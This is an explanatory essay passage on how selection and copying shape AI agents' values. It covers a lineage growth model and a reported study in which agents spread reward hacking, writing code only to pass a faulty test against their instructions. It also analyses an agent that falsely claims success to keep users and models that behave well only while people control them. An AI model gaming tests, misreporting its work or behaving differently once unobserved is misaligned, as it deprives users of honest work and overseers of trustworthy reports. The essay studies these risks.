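Brennan and colleagues work out which behaviour selection would favour among copies of an AI agent. They call all the copies of one agent a *lineage*. In each generation, every copy faces the same situation and must choose between completing its task and obeying a rule of conduct. For example, an assistant might have to decide whether to send someone a confidential document. The environment then rewards one of the two actions. Each copy that chose the rewarded action leaves *m* copies, and the others leave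 none.

Let *p* be the probability that the environment rewards the task, and *f* the share of copies that choose the task. The lineage multiplies by *mf* when the environment rewards the task and by *m*(1 − *f*) when it rewards good conduct. Its long-run growth rate is the average logarithm of these factors:

log *m* + *p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*).

This is highest when *f* = *p*, so the lineage that grows fastest divides its copies in the same proportions as the environment divides its rewards. Any other division lowers the growth rate by

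*p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)).

Blume and Easley's survival index contains the same expression, with a trader's beliefs in place of the division of copies. If a lineage's growth rate is 0.01 per generation below that of the best lineage, it will typically be about 37 per cent as large after 100 generations.

In Brennan and colleagues' main example, the environment rewards the task in 80 per cent of generations. The table adds the assumption that each successful copy leaves two copies.

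| Share of copies choosing the task | Chance that a copy succeeds | Growth in expected number of copies | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | × 1.60 | Extinction |
| 90% | 74% | × 1.48 | × 1.16 |
| 80% | 68% | × 1.36 | × 1.21 |
| 50% | 50% | × 1.00 | × 1.00 |

A copy is most likely to succeed if it always chooses the task. But if every copy does so, the whole lineage dies the first time the environment rewards good conduct, which happens after five generations on average. A lineage in which 80% of copies choose the task and 20% choose good conduct loses some copies in every generation but survives.

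A copy maker that wants the highest expected number of copies should send them all to the task. After 20 generations, it would have just over a 1 per cent chance of having about a million copies, and otherwise it would have none. An art lover whose utility is the logarithm of its lineage's size would choose the 80/20 split and outlast the copy maker. In this environment, selection would therefore favour the art lover over an agent that wants descendants for their own sake but has the wrong attitude to risk.

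The result depends on all the copies having the same luck. If each customer judged its own copy independently, luck would average out across the lineage, and always choosing the task would be best. If the copies have the same luck in half of all generations, choosing the task 88 per cent of the time is best. A developer can also restart an extinct lineage from stored weights, so extinction is less final than the model assumes.

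Brennan and colleagues use the model to compare agents trained in different ways. An environment that rewards only finished tasks favours agents that always choose the task. These agents die out when they enter an environment that sometimes rewards good conduct. An agent that weighs tasks against rules by a fixed formula lasts longer, but if the formula gives any weight to the task's value, the agent will break any rule for a valuable enough task.

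A third agent learns from experience how often people reward each action in each situation. Suppose it starts equally likely to obey or break a rule, and people then reward obedience 100 times in a row. With the simplest version of the learning rule, its probability of breaking the rule falls to 1/102, or about 1 per cent. If it then moves to an environment that rewards only finished tasks, 10 experiences there raise the probability to about 10 per cent, and 100 raise it to 50 per cent. Past breeding can therefore protect good behaviour for a while after control lapses, but violations become more common long before the agent's usual behaviour reverses.

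This pattern can arise without learning. If a population contains many lineages with suitable starting mixtures of behaviour, selection among them changes the population's average behaviour by exactly the same rule. In either case, selection acts only on agents' behaviour and not on their reasons for it.

### Cheating without reproduction

Behaviour can also spread among AI agents that leave no offspring. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of which ran on gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. Their instructions prohibited writing code just to pass that test and required them to report the problem if they couldn't complete the task honestly.

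Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of one another's code, labelled as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats reduced cheating but did not stop it. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

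Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated from the start. On the first problem, 11 per cent of agents cheated in the first round after the initial cheat, and 30 per cent cheated three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12 per cent.

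In terms of the Price equation, this rise was entirely due to transmission. The number of agents stayed the same and their weights didn't change, so no agent's disposition became more common by reproduction. We can also treat the cheats themselves as reproducing. An accepted cheat then had more "offspring" than an identical one with a different label, which is selection between pieces of code rather than between agents.

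The experiments are weak evidence that agents acquired new terminal values. An agent may have wanted to pass the tests all along and learned from the record that cheating was possible and apparently allowed. One sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests greatly increased cheating, even when there was no cheat to copy. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence.

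The habit also faded quickly. Within one conversation, agents cheated on a new problem 70 per cent of the time if they had seen an accepted cheat and 32 per cent of the time if they hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem. The effect might last longer if developers trained later models on the accepted cheats, but Vaid did not test this.

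Models differed in how easily they picked up the habit. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was shown an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. A customer who wanted honest work would have good reason to choose it over gpt-5.6-luna, but a customer who tested the models only one at a time would see much less difference between them.

### What users can select

Customers are most likely to select against values that make an agent visibly worse at its job. An agent that spent a tenth of its working time on art would be slower or more expensive than its rivals, and customers could drop it without knowing why it was slow. They would also notice if an agent was so short-sighted that it neglected any task longer than an hour. An agent that wanted to make art only after its work was done, or a thousand years later, would not lose customers.

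Values that affect behaviour only in rare situations are harder to select against. In Brennan and colleagues' model, a policy's overall loss of growth is its average loss across all situations, weighted by how often each arises. Suppose two AI models differ in only one situation in a million, where the worse one loses 1 unit of growth. Its average disadvantage is one millionth per generation, so the worse one would take about a million generations to fall to 37 per cent of its rival's size. Developers replace their models far too few times for such a small pressure to matter, even if the rare behaviour would be disastrous.

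Users can also select for the wrong value if they see only part of what an agent does. Suppose two agents each fail at 10 per cent of their tasks. One admits every failure, while the other always claims success, and users catch a fifth of its lies. If users drop an agent whenever they learn of a failure, the honest agent loses 10 per cent of its users in each round and the dishonest one loses 2 per cent. If they start with the same number of users, the dishonest agent has about 2.3 times as many as the honest one after ten rounds. To remove this advantage, a lie that users catch would have to lose the agent five times as many users as an admitted failure.

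*What Does AI Want?*, by Boudry, argues that apparent deception by language models is unlike deception in nature because a model's future copies don't depend on how well it deceives. That may be true of many laboratory examples, but not of the dishonest agent here, which keeps its users because they believe it. Developers can counter this by looking for deception and training their next model against it, as Boudry says they do, but this works only if they find the deception.

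Selection by users could not remove a model that behaved well while people controlled its copying and differently afterwards, because its values would not affect its behaviour until people could no longer select against them. Chassang's farms could avoid hidden defectors because they could read one another's constitutions. Müller and colleagues expect that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour. Boudry agrees that this is probably true, and notes that breeders did the same for thousands of years before anyone understood genes.
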